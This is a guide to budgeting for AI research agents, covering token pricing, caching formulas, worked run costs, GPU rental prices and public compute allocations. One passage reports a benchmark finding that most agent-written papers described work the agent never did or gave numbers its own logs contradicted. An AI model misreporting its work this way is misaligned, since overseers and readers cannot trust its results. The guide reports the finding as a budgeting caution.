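# What it costs to run AI research agents, and what academic and nonprofit groups can afford

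## How research agents work and what is billed

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can read papers, write code, start experiments and act on the results for hours or days without human input. Whoever runs the agent pays for the text the model reads and writes and for the computers its experiments use. The total cost may range from a few cents for a small bug fix to thousands of dollars for a week-long project.

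*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests research agents on follow-up studies. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied fifteen of their own papers and an unpublished idea for a follow-up to each. An agent received the paper with its code and data, did the follow-up on its own, and produced a new paper with code and logs. A run is one agent working on one task from start to finish, and an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour of clock time. The benchmark took 135 runs and 1,943 agent-hours, or about fourteen hours per run. None of the 135 papers met every condition the scientists had set.

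Cost matters most to groups outside the AI companies, such as doctoral students with small research allowances, grant-funded university labs, and nonprofits with a dozen staff and a few donors. Money has always bought research labour, but hiring and training take time. With agents, a group that has a grant can put a hundred parallel workers on a project within a day. If research labour is sold by the token, budgets decide who has it. In AI safety, this also affects who can check the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic report that their models now help to build the next ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team drawn mostly from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, tested from outside the companies how far agents can do such work. The test required thousands of dollars' worth of model usage.

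### Tokens and the agent loop

AI companies bill for the use of their models by the token, which is a short piece of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. The tokens a model reads are called input, and the tokens it writes are called output. Output costs more (five times as much on Anthropic's price list). Many models also reason at length before they answer. This reasoning does not appear in the answer, but the user pays for it as output, so a two-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

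A research agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a model and gets text back. It connects through the model company's application programming interface (API), and the company charges per token for both the text sent and the text returned.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer.

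The cost comes from sending the whole history again with each request. This is necessary because the model retains nothing between requests, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows an agent through four turns as it fixes failing software tests. The table below uses the same steps, with round token counts chosen for illustration.

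| Turn | What happens | Input tokens sent | New tokens added to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reads the task and asks to run the tests | 10,000 | 2,000 (test report) |
| 2 | It asks for the two relevant files | 12,000 | 8,000 (file contents) |
| 3 | It edits one file and reruns the tests | 20,000 | 2,000 (edit and new report) |
| 4 | It reports that the tests pass | 22,000 | none that it reads again |

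The history holds 22,000 tokens at the end, but the user has sent 64,000. The gap widens quickly as runs get longer. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. By the hundredth request, the history has grown to 208,000 tokens, but the user has sent 10.9 million in total. Doubling the run to 200 turns almost quadruples that total, to 41.8 million. A chat also re-sends its history, but the total stays small over a dozen short messages.

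*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' token use by running eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem answered in a single response. Most of the extra tokens were input. The newest models in the study date from around the end of 2025, so these multiples have probably changed since, though the mechanism behind them has not.

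Prompt caching greatly reduces the cost. The company stores text that the model has already processed, and when the next request opens with exactly the same text, it bills the re-reading at a much lower rate, a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models. Even with the 25% surcharge that Anthropic adds for storing text the first time, caching cuts the input bill for the hundred-turn run above to about an eighth. Bolin writes that caching makes the model's work grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. The bill still grows faster than the conversation, because the user pays the reduced rate every time a token is re-read. In the hundred-turn example, re-reading makes up four fifths of the input bill even at that rate. Bai and colleagues found that cached re-reading was also the largest expense at every stage of real runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

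Caches are also easy to lose. The match has to hold from the first character, so switching to another model mid-run makes the company process the whole history again, and changing the list of tools does the same in some set-ups. Cached text also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes or, at a higher storage rate, an hour, and research agents often have to wait for experiments. An agent that starts a three-hour training job and sends nothing until the job ends will then pay at least the full rate for its entire history.

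That history can only grow to the size of the model's context window, the most text the model can handle in one request. For recent Claude models, this is a million tokens. As a run nears the limit, the agent program replaces the older history with a summary. This makes later turns cheaper, though Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the run may be lost.

### What a project pays for

A project that uses research agents has four costs: inference, experiment compute, human supervision, and runs that fail or need repeating.

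Inference cost is what the project pays for the tokens the model reads and writes. It depends on the model's prices, the number of turns, the amount of text the tools return, and how much the model reasons at each step, which users can adjust on many models. Some agents start other agents for side tasks, which use more tokens. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets the user cap the number of turns or the dollars spent, but neither cap is on by default.

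Experiment compute is the processor time for the training and test runs that an agent starts, mostly on GPUs, the chips on which AI models train and run. The amount needed depends more on the research question than on the choice of agent. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists what each of the fifteen problems needed. Nine could run on a single server processor, and the other six were given a machine with eight H200s, high-end Nvidia GPUs. The amount also depends on the number of experiments, and agents start a lot of them. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, one Claude model tried more than 50 ways of correcting the behaviour of another in 60 hours.

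The all-in cost is inference cost plus experiment compute. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, for example, reports about $22 per agent-hour over 800 agent-hours. This covers tokens and model training but not people's time.

People have to write the task, decide which actions the agent may take without asking, and judge the result. Their time belongs in a separate column, since it usually comes out of salaries. How much time they need depends mainly on how easy the result is to check. One person can oversee many runs when a program can score the work, but open-ended research has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers grade an agent's attempt at the same research questions. Each review took an expert days, which limited the study to two papers. Lee and colleagues wrote the grading conditions in advance and had another model apply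 them, which is much faster, but the scientists still made 112 edits to the draft conditions and task descriptions. Some of this work can also lower the token bill. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a careful task description can substantially reduce token spend for certain coding tasks.

Failed runs cost as much as successful ones, and often more, because the company charges for tokens whether or not the work is any good. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on the ones that all of them solved. Even on the same problem, the most expensive of four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times the tokens of another. The more expensive runs did not produce better answers, and in them the agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

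The cost of failed runs depends on the success rate and on how quickly someone can recognise a failure. If one run in four succeeds, a group pays for four runs, on average, to get one usable result. Someone must also tell the good run from the other three, which can take considerable time. Of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues collected, 114 failed a check for basic honesty, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers the recorded evidence contradicted. Someone reading only the finished papers could easily miss these problems.

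The project by Kirgis and colleagues had all four costs. For each of two questions, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 for Anthropic's models and a separate GPU budget. The agents did all the engineering without help. Human experts then spent days reviewing the papers and rejected both. A larger budget would probably not have changed this, because both runs ended with more than half of the model money unspent. The evidence is thin because there were only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have since overtaken the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.8. But a repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. For open-ended projects, it seems prudent to budget for agents as engineering labour and assume that people will still supply most of the judgement about what is worth doing.

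### Ways of paying for the model

The simplest arrangement is to pay per token through an API. The group pays for what it uses and can stop at any time, but it learns the price of a run only at the end. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the study by Bai and colleagues, told Smith (2026) in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* that "you only see the token costs after everything is done."

API users pay half the usual price for batch processing, which means submitting a large set of requests that don't need immediate answers. Most batches finish in under an hour, according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*. This is of little use for the agent's own loop, because each request depends on the answer to the last one and a hundred turns could mean a hundred waits. It suits bulk work inside an experiment, such as putting the same thousand questions to a model and grading the replies.

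API accounts also have rate limits, which cap the tokens or requests an account may use in a given time, however much the user is willing to pay. According to its *Rate limits* page, Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. Tokens re-read from the cache don't count towards the input limit, so an agent that caches much of its input can process several times the nominal limit. Most accounts also have a monthly spending cap.

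A subscription replaces per-token billing with a flat monthly fee and a cap on use. Bai and colleagues note that flat fees work for chat because a typical user uses a predictable, limited number of tokens, which is not true of agents. A buyer therefore needs to check the cap. A doctoral student who runs one agent at a time may stay below it for most of the month, but a lab that wants to run fifty agents overnight will not.

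API credits are prepaid or donated model use, and the holder can spend them only with the company that issued them. Donated credits can make a project possible that no grant would fund, but they tie it to one company's models and don't cover GPUs or salaries. Several of Anthropic's subscription plans also include monthly API credits, according to the company's *How can I advance my Claude API usage to tier 2*.

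The remaining option is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware. The group then pays for GPU hours instead of tokens. No company sets a rate limit, but the machine costs as much while the agent waits for an experiment as while it works, so the saving depends on keeping the machine busy and on whether the model is good enough. Lee and colleagues tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and none passed the honesty check on any of the fifteen problems. GPT-6 Astra, which is available only from OpenAI, passed on eleven.

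Academic groups may also have a compute allocation, which is processor time that a university or national computing centre awards to a researcher. They can use it to run experiments and, if the centre's rules and machines allow it, an open-weight model, but they can't use it to pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

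## Estimating the token bill of a run

A group that pays per token can estimate the cost of a run in advance from the model's prices, the length of the opening prompt, the number of turns, and the amount of text each turn adds. Prices are public, but the group has to guess the other figures until it has tried a few runs. A wrong guess about the number of turns causes the largest error, because doubling the number of turns more than doubles the bill.

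### Current prices

The table lists early December 2026 prices, in dollars per million tokens, for leading models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell to the public.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $8 | $8 | $4 |
| Output | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| Writing to the cache | $10 for 5 minutes, $16 for an hour (assumed) | $10 for 30 minutes, $20 for 12 hours | no separate charge |
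| Reading from the cache | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Batch requests | half price | half price | half price |
| Prompts over 272,000 tokens | no surcharge listed | double for input and cache, 1.5 times for output | no surcharge |

All the Claude prices except the one for cache writes come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In October 2025, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the input price to cache text for five minutes and twice the input price to cache it for an hour. It kept those ratios for Mythos 5.1, a restricted version of Fable 5.1, and the table assumes they still hold for Fable 5.2.

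OpenAI charges twice as much as Anthropic for reading from the cache, but its shortest storage period is six times as long, which helps agents that wait for experiments. OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts is less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rule for the previous model, and TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, gives the same rule for the current one. OpenAI's price table for GPT-6.2 Astra has no column for long prompts, so a group planning long runs should check its first bills for the surcharge.

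Argon and Carbon cost half as much as the other two models for both input and output, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Until November 30, Google returned half of what customers spent on them as credits, so anyone who based a budget on November's costs after credits now pays double. The software vendor Morph's price guide, *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), adds that Argon caches repeated text automatically and charges the same rate for prompts of any length. Google will start charging for cache writes on two cheaper Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, on January 12, 2027.

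Some discounts and surcharges depend on how the group uses the model. Anthropic applies its batch discount on top of the caching discount. OpenAI takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight, but like batch processing, these options rarely suit an agent's own loop. Fast mode doubles input and output prices at both companies. All three companies add 10% to keep processing in a particular region, which may affect projects whose funders or ethics boards restrict where data can go. Web searches also cost extra. OpenAI, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 searches and bills the text of the results as input.

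### The formula

Suppose an agent's first request contains S tokens, made up of instructions, tool descriptions and the task. Each turn adds d tokens to the history, some written by the model and some returned by the tools. The second request contains S + d tokens, the third S + 2d, and the last of N requests S + (N − 1)d.

To get the total, add up all N requests. The opening prompt appears in every one, which gives N·S. The additions come to d times 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1), and that series sums to N(N − 1)/2. So:

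**tokens read = N·S + d·N(N − 1)/2**

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the second grows roughly with its square. The two are equal when N = 1 + 2S/d. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn reaches that point at turn 41, after which the accumulated history makes up most of the tokens it has read. In *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, Oz also gives the rule of thumb that the bill grows with the square of the session's length.

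Caching splits this reading into two parts with different prices. Each token enters the cache once, so the agent writes S + (N − 1)d tokens to the cache and reads the rest from it. If the model also produces o tokens of output per turn, the cost of the run is:

**cost = w·[S + (N − 1)d] + r·[tokens read − S − (N − 1)d] + p·N·o**

Here w, r and p are the prices per token for cache writes, cache reads and output. Bai and colleagues use the same method for real runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and add a fourth item for input that the agent sends without caching.

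The formula treats d as constant, but it always varies between turns. In one 31-turn run that Bai and colleagues tracked, the cost of re-reading rose steadily, but the expensive turns were those in which the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote something long. An average value of d is good enough for an estimate unless the large additions are concentrated near the start, because the agent will then re-read them many times.

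### A 300-turn run

An agent might start with 20,000 tokens of context and work for 300 turns. Each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 400 written by the model and 600 returned by tools. Because the agent rereads its whole context every turn, it reads 300 × 20,000 + 1,000 × 44,850 tokens, or 50.85 million. If Fable 5.2 processed all of that as new input, the input would cost $406.80 and the output $4.80, about $412 in total.

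With caching, the same run costs about $18:

| | Tokens (millions) | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 0.319 | $10.00 | $3.19 |
| Cache reads | 50.531 | $0.20 | $10.11 |
| Output | 0.120 | $40.00 | $4.80 |
| Total | | | $18.10 |

If the run takes three hours, it costs $6 an hour, but the same 300 turns in one hour would cost $18 an hour. Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers cost $22 per agent-hour, but that figure includes model training.

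Longer runs cost disproportionately more, even with caching. The next table changes only the number of turns. At 980 turns, the history almost fills Fable's million-token context window.

| Turns | Tokens read (millions) | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | $57 | $4 |
| 300 | 51 | $412 | $18 |
| 600 | 192 | $1,543 | $54 |
| 980 | 499 | $4,010 | $125 |

Doubling the run from 300 to 600 turns triples the bill, from $18 to $54. Two separate 300-turn runs cost $36, so a project that splits naturally into independent parts costs less as several shorter runs.

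The weakest assumption in the example is probably the 400 tokens of output. A model that reasons at length can write far more than that before each step. If it wrote another 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, and the agent program did not keep them in the history, output would cost $28.80 of the run's $42 total. Turning down the reasoning setting would then save more than any change to the history.

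On GPT-6.2 Astra, the same run costs about $28 at the ordinary rates. But the last 47 requests each exceed 272,000 tokens, and if the surcharge applies to them, the total is about $35. On Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon, the run costs about $14 if Google's automatic caching catches every repetition. These comparisons assume that each model would take the same 300 turns, which is unlikely.

Fable's price has fallen over two updates, mostly for cache reads. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* shows that the only price that changed between them was for cache reads, which fell from $1 to $0.25. With Fable 5.2, the prices of input, output and cache reads all fell by a fifth. The 300-turn run would have cost about $61 on Fable 5 and $23 on Fable 5.1. Anyone using a published Fable 5 cost to plan a similar run today could therefore overestimate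 the bill by a factor of three, or by only 25% if the run doesn't use caching.

### What breaks the cache, and what a shorter history saves

The $18 estimate assumes that the earlier history is in the cache for each request. If it isn't, the whole history has to be stored again, at fifty times the price of reading it. At turn 150, when the history holds 169,000 tokens, storing it again costs $1.69, compared with three cents to read it.

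Losing the cache once, such as while the agent waits for a three-hour training job, would add only about $3 even at the end of this run. If the agent waited more than five minutes before every tenth request, the lost caches would add $51 and bring the run to $69. Storing text for an hour instead of five minutes would prevent all of those losses, as long as no pause lasted more than an hour, and would add only about $2 to the original bill. If every pause outlasted the cache, the run would cost $513, and the group would save money by turning caching off.

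A change near the start of the prompt also causes a cache miss. A program that puts the current time at the top of its instructions, for example, will miss the cache on every request. Putting fixed text first and adding anything new at the end avoids this.

Large documents are expensive because the agent resends them with every later request. If it opens a 125,000-token research paper on turn 10, the remaining 290 requests all include the paper, which adds about $8.50, almost half the cost of the original run. A 5,000-token extract would add 34 cents. The agent could also have a second agent read the paper and return a page of notes, which keeps the full text out of the main history.

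The program can also shorten the history by replacing it with a summary from time to time. If it does this after turns 100 and 200, each time keeping the opening prompt and a 5,000-token summary, the total reading falls from 51 million tokens to about 22 million. On Fable 5.2 this lowers the bill only from $18 to about $13, because cached reading is so cheap. A summary can also drop instructions that the agent still needs, so there is little reason to use one on Fable 5.2 in a run of this length. The case is stronger on GPT-6.2 Astra, where the bill falls from $35 to about $18, partly because no request gets long enough to incur the surcharge.

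### How much runs of the same task differ

The formula gives a single figure, but an agent that repeats a task will take different steps each time. The best data on this come from a study by Bai and colleagues, published in April 2026. They tested eight models on the 500 software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with four runs per problem, using the same agent program, OpenHands, for every model. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

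The study found a spread of up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task, but only about twofold on average. The thirtyfold figure is the largest gap in some 16,000 runs, and it may compare different models, since the abstract refers only to runs "on the same task". The twofold figure is the ratio between one model's most expensive and cheapest runs on a problem, averaged over all 500 problems, so it is closer to what a user can expect.

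That average gives a rough margin of error. If costs follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of expensive runs, a twofold gap between the extremes of four runs implies a standard deviation of about a third of the mean. A run expected to cost $18 would then often cost between $12 and $24. Research projects probably vary more, because the problems in the study were software fixes, most of which a developer could finish within an hour or so, and the costlier problems varied more between runs.

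When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The agents determined how much they spent, and getting stuck makes an agent spend more, so this result does not show whether a larger budget would help. Testing that would require giving agents different budgets for the same task.

The choice of model also changes the token count. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The ranking was much the same on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so problem difficulty alone does not explain the differences. A model with a higher price per token may therefore cost no more per task. Willison, who blogs about programming and AI, quotes a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that GPT-6 Astra cost about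 the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding-agent tests, despite its higher token price. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models do demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If so, estimates for these models based on an older model's token counts will be too high.

Bai and colleagues tested whether agents can forecast their own token use. They gave each model the same tools and software project, but asked it to estimate the tokens needed rather than fix the problem. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 kept the estimate below 6% of the task's cost and did nearly as well as the best model. Newer models may forecast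 better, but a group shouldn't rely on their estimates without checking them.

Human judgement did not predict token use much better. Software developers had sorted the 500 problems by how long each would take a person, but this order matched token use only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match). About 7% of the problems rated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A principal investigator who budgets by how hard each task looks will make the same kind of mistake.

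### From a pilot to a budget

A group can estimate the bill by running the agent a few times on typical tasks and recording its token use. Each API response lists how many tokens the model read as new input, wrote to the cache, read from the cache and produced as output. Multiplying each count by its price and adding the results gives the cost of the run. Firecrawl, a software company, used this method to compare three Claude models over 57 short test runs, which cost $26 in total. A pilot for a research project will cost more per run, but it can still be a small part of the budget.

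The same four counts show whether caching is working. In a healthy run, the number of tokens written to the cache is close to the length of the final history, which is 319,000 in the example above. If the cache were lost every tenth turn, the number would be about 5.5 million. A group that sees a number that high should look for long pauses or changes near the top of the prompt. Recording the number of turns and whether the result was usable is also useful, because the group will need both if it later changes the task or the model.

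Suppose five pilot runs cost $11, $14, $16, $19 and $40. The mean is $20, so forty more runs should cost about $800. Most runs cost less than the mean, but budgeting the median of $16 per run would leave the group short, because the budget also has to cover occasional $40 runs.

The group also needs a reserve. If k pilot runs have a standard deviation of s, a reasonable reserve for n further runs is:

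**reserve = 2·s·n·√(1/n + 1/k)**

The 1/n under the root accounts for chance variation in the coming runs, and the 1/k accounts for possible error in the pilot's mean. In this example s is about $11.55 and the reserve about $440, which brings the budget to roughly $1,240. Most of the reserve is needed because five runs are too few to estimate the mean precisely. With ten pilot runs and the same spread, it would fall to about $330. The reserve is a rough estimate because it is based on five runs, one of them a large outlier, and a cautious group might hold more. It does not cover a change of plan, such as a new model or a longer task, which would require a new pilot.

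A reserve does not limit what a single run can spend, so each run also needs a hard cap. With a cap of $50 per run, the forty runs cannot cost more than about $2,000. The caps in Anthropic's toolkit are off by default, so someone has to set them. Accuracy was flat in the more expensive software repair runs, which suggests that a cap somewhat above the costliest pilot run would lose few good results, at least in that kind of work. A research run, however, might be expensive because the agent is doing an extra control experiment, and stopping it before it has saved its work wastes everything spent so far. It therefore makes sense to have the agent save results as it goes, and to have the program alert a person well before the limit. Bai and colleagues also suggest using the agent's own rough cost forecast to warn the user or ask for approval before an expensive run starts.

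A cap on token spending does not limit what the agent spends on hardware. If the run hits its $50 token limit just after starting a training job on eight rented GPUs, the job may keep running, so the GPUs need their own time limit.

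## Experiment compute and university allocations

If an agent trains or tests another model, the group pays for GPU time as well as tokens. For example, an agent might study whether a certain kind of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) makes a model less honest. It could use a few thousand tokens to write a training script and read the results, and running the script could take half an hour on a GPU.

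An agent whose experiments only query Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra needs no GPUs, but the queries add to the project's token costs. Much AI safety research changes a model's parameters or examines its internals, which usually requires an open-weight model and GPUs to run it on.

### Estimating the GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The estimate for a project is:

**GPU-hours = (experiments × hours each × GPUs each + evaluation) × rerun factor**

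The first three numbers can come from a trial run or a similar published experiment. Evaluation, which means testing each model after training, is easy to underestimate. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), a project on turning business questions into database queries, generating and evaluating outputs took about half of the GPU time.

The rerun factor covers crashes, bugs, abandoned ideas and repeats. Papers are a poor guide to it because they usually list only the runs behind their results. *IADR* (2026), a paper on simulating moving surfaces with neural networks, lists training runs totaling 284 GPU-hours, but the whole project used more than 2,900. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that the full project used more compute than the final runs, mostly because of extra training launches. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation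 Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 140 papers with survey answers from their first authors. The first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases, and fewer in 15%.

The right factor depends on which experiments the group has counted. If the count already includes the agent's exploratory runs, a factor of 1.5 or 2 may be enough to cover crashes and repeats. If it includes only the experiments planned for the final paper, the factor could reach ten.

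### Rental prices and two worked cases

Rental prices for the same chip vary more than fourfold. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. Amazon's prepaid blocks of eight H100s cost $5.97 per GPU-hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, but an index of actual transactions with smaller cloud companies was $2.74. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, reports an H100 price close to that index at one such company, Massed Compute, which also rented out the newer H200 for $3.62 an hour and the older A100 for $1.35.

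The small case below is 150 half-hour fine-tuning runs on one H100. The larger case is 40 twelve-hour training runs on a machine with eight H200s. The allowances for evaluation and reruns are assumptions.

| | Small case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 150 × 0.5 hours × 1 GPU = 75 GPU-hours | 40 × 12 hours × 8 GPUs = 3,840 GPU-hours |
| Evaluation | 10 minutes per run = 25 GPU-hours | 1 hour per run on all 8 GPUs = 320 GPU-hours |
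| Rerun factor | 1.5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 GPU-hours | 8,320 GPU-hours |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2.74 | $3.62 |
| Cost | $411 | about $30,100 |

The GPU time for the small case would cost $530 at the median advertised price and about $900 at Amazon's price. An agent that used two turns on each of the 150 runs would take 300 turns, which cost about $20 in tokens on Fable 5.2 with hour-long caching. The GPUs would therefore cost about twenty times as much as the tokens.

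The larger case is not unusually expensive by academic standards. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), which tests lower-precision arithmetic for training language models, reports about 13,400 GPU-hours for its main experiments but gives no figure for preliminary ones. At $2.74 an hour, the main experiments alone would cost about $37,000. The rerun factor is the biggest uncertainty at this scale. If the larger case needed ten times its planned hours, as *IADR* did, it would cost about $150,000.

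Both estimates assume that the group pays only for hours when the GPUs are working. Eight H100s left on by mistake from Friday evening to Monday morning would cost about $1,300, three times the whole budget of the small case. Having each job shut down its own machine when it ends is safer.

Availability can be as much of a problem as price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs for rent without a contract had sold out. A grant budget based on late-2025 prices may now be too low.

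### What academics already have

Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no cloud-computing budget. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper on foundation models (large models such as GPT and Llama) also used four GPUs between 2022 and 2024. The mean was 46 because a few papers used very large numbers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which examined 13,921 papers on language processing, also found GPUs concentrated in a small group of papers. The last two studies depend on what papers disclose, and in the one by Hao and colleagues only about one paper in six gave its number of GPUs.

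Four GPUs could finish the small case in under two days. The larger case would take them about twelve weeks without a break, even if the agent could adapt the eight-GPU runs to fit. Groups can often wait longer instead of using more hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) showed that four GPUs could reproduce in 18 days a one-billion-parameter language model that had originally taken 64 GPUs three days.

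A group with four GPUs will probably run short of them sooner if it uses agents. A student who needs a day to set up an experiment leaves the GPUs idle for much of the week, but an agent can write the next script in minutes. Ten agents sharing four GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for a free one, so the group would gain little from more tokens until it had more GPUs.

Buying hardware has also become harder. StoreHub (2026) estimates that rising memory prices cut academic equipment budgets' purchasing power for memory-rich systems by 40–60% between proposal and award.

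Some university clusters charge for use, though usually less than a cloud company does. Caltech's *Rates* work out at $1.44 per H100-hour for the first $6,400 a group spends in a year, falling to $0.84 and then $0.72 as spending rises. The small case would cost $216 there. The larger one would cost about $11,750, assuming each rate applies only to the spending within its band, compared with $30,100 on the open market. Some universities give time away. At the University of Illinois, according to NCSA's *Types of Delta Allocations*, local researchers who have been unable to get national time can request start-up awards of up to 1,000 GPU-hours on the Delta supercomputer.

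Shared systems are not always full. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a network of more than 1,400 GPUs across US institutions. Average utilisation was 21% before the network introduced reservations for A100s and 31% afterwards. The GPUs range from old gaming cards to H200s, so some of the idle capacity is probably hardware that few people want. That hardware may still suit small fine-tuning runs, which an agent can schedule around other users' work.

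### Public allocations

The United States has two overlapping national programs that allocate computing time. ACCESS, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), distributes time on publicly funded supercomputers for research in any field. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) does the same for AI projects and adds donations from companies. In the UK, the AI Research Resource (AIRR) allocates time on the Isambard-AI and Zenith supercomputers.

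ACCESS awards credits, which researchers exchange for time on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists limits of 400,000 credits for an Explore project, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* gives the Discover limit as 11,250 H100-hours on the DeltaAI supercomputer, or about 133 credits per hour. The table below applies that rate to the other two project types and values every GPU-hour at the H100 transaction price of $2.74.

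| Program and route | GPU-hours | Rental value | Time to use them | Open to nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | about 3,000 | $8,200 | length of grant, or 12 months | yes |
| ACCESS Discover | about 11,250 | $30,800 | length of grant, or 12 months | yes |
| ACCESS Accelerate | about 22,500 | $61,700 | length of grant, or 12 months | yes |
| NAIRR start-up | varies by machine | varies | up to 3 months | yes |
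| NAIRR research | no fixed limit | varies | 12 months | yes |
| AIRR Gateway | up to 10,000 | $27,400 | 3 months | yes |
| AIRR Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | $54,800 | 3 months | registered businesses only |
| AIRR Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | $137,000 to $3.8 million | 6 or 12 months | yes, in priority fields |

The small case would use a twentieth of an Explore project's allocation, which requires only a short overview. If an H100 can substitute for an H200, the larger case fits within a Discover project, which requires a one-page proposal. For both, ACCESS checks only that the applicant is eligible and the machine is suitable. A panel reviews Accelerate proposals, and larger requests go into a round held every six months.

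According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, researchers get half their credits at the start and the rest after a progress report. In the larger case, the first half of a Discover award would run out after about 5,600 of the 8,320 hours, so the group should write its report before then. The centre that runs a machine can refuse an exchange if the machine is too busy.

According to the ACCESS allocation policies, researchers at US universities and nonprofits can lead projects without a grant, and graduate students can lead Explore and Discover projects under an adviser's guidance. The work has to be publishable. Retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated researchers can't lead a project or use another team's allocation, which excludes independent AI safety researchers unless an institution takes them on.

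NAIRR is slower for full awards, but its reviewers answer start-up requests, which are for trials, within two weeks (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Research proposals take up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts. At the longest, that is almost as long as the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues, which took 123 days. A group that expects to use agents in the spring would therefore need to apply in the autumn, and could use a start-up award in the meantime to measure how many hours its experiments need. Proposals have to justify the request with a calculation like the ones above, and Dahan and colleagues list missing calculations among the common reasons that proposals fall short.

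*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, describes the Gateway route, which is open to UK-based researchers from universities, industry and other organisations. This should include most research nonprofits. Successful applicants receive processor time but no money. The three-month limit is tight, since using all 10,000 GPU hours means keeping four to five GPUs busy day and night. The Rapid Access route supports businesses developing AI products, so few safety nonprofits would qualify.

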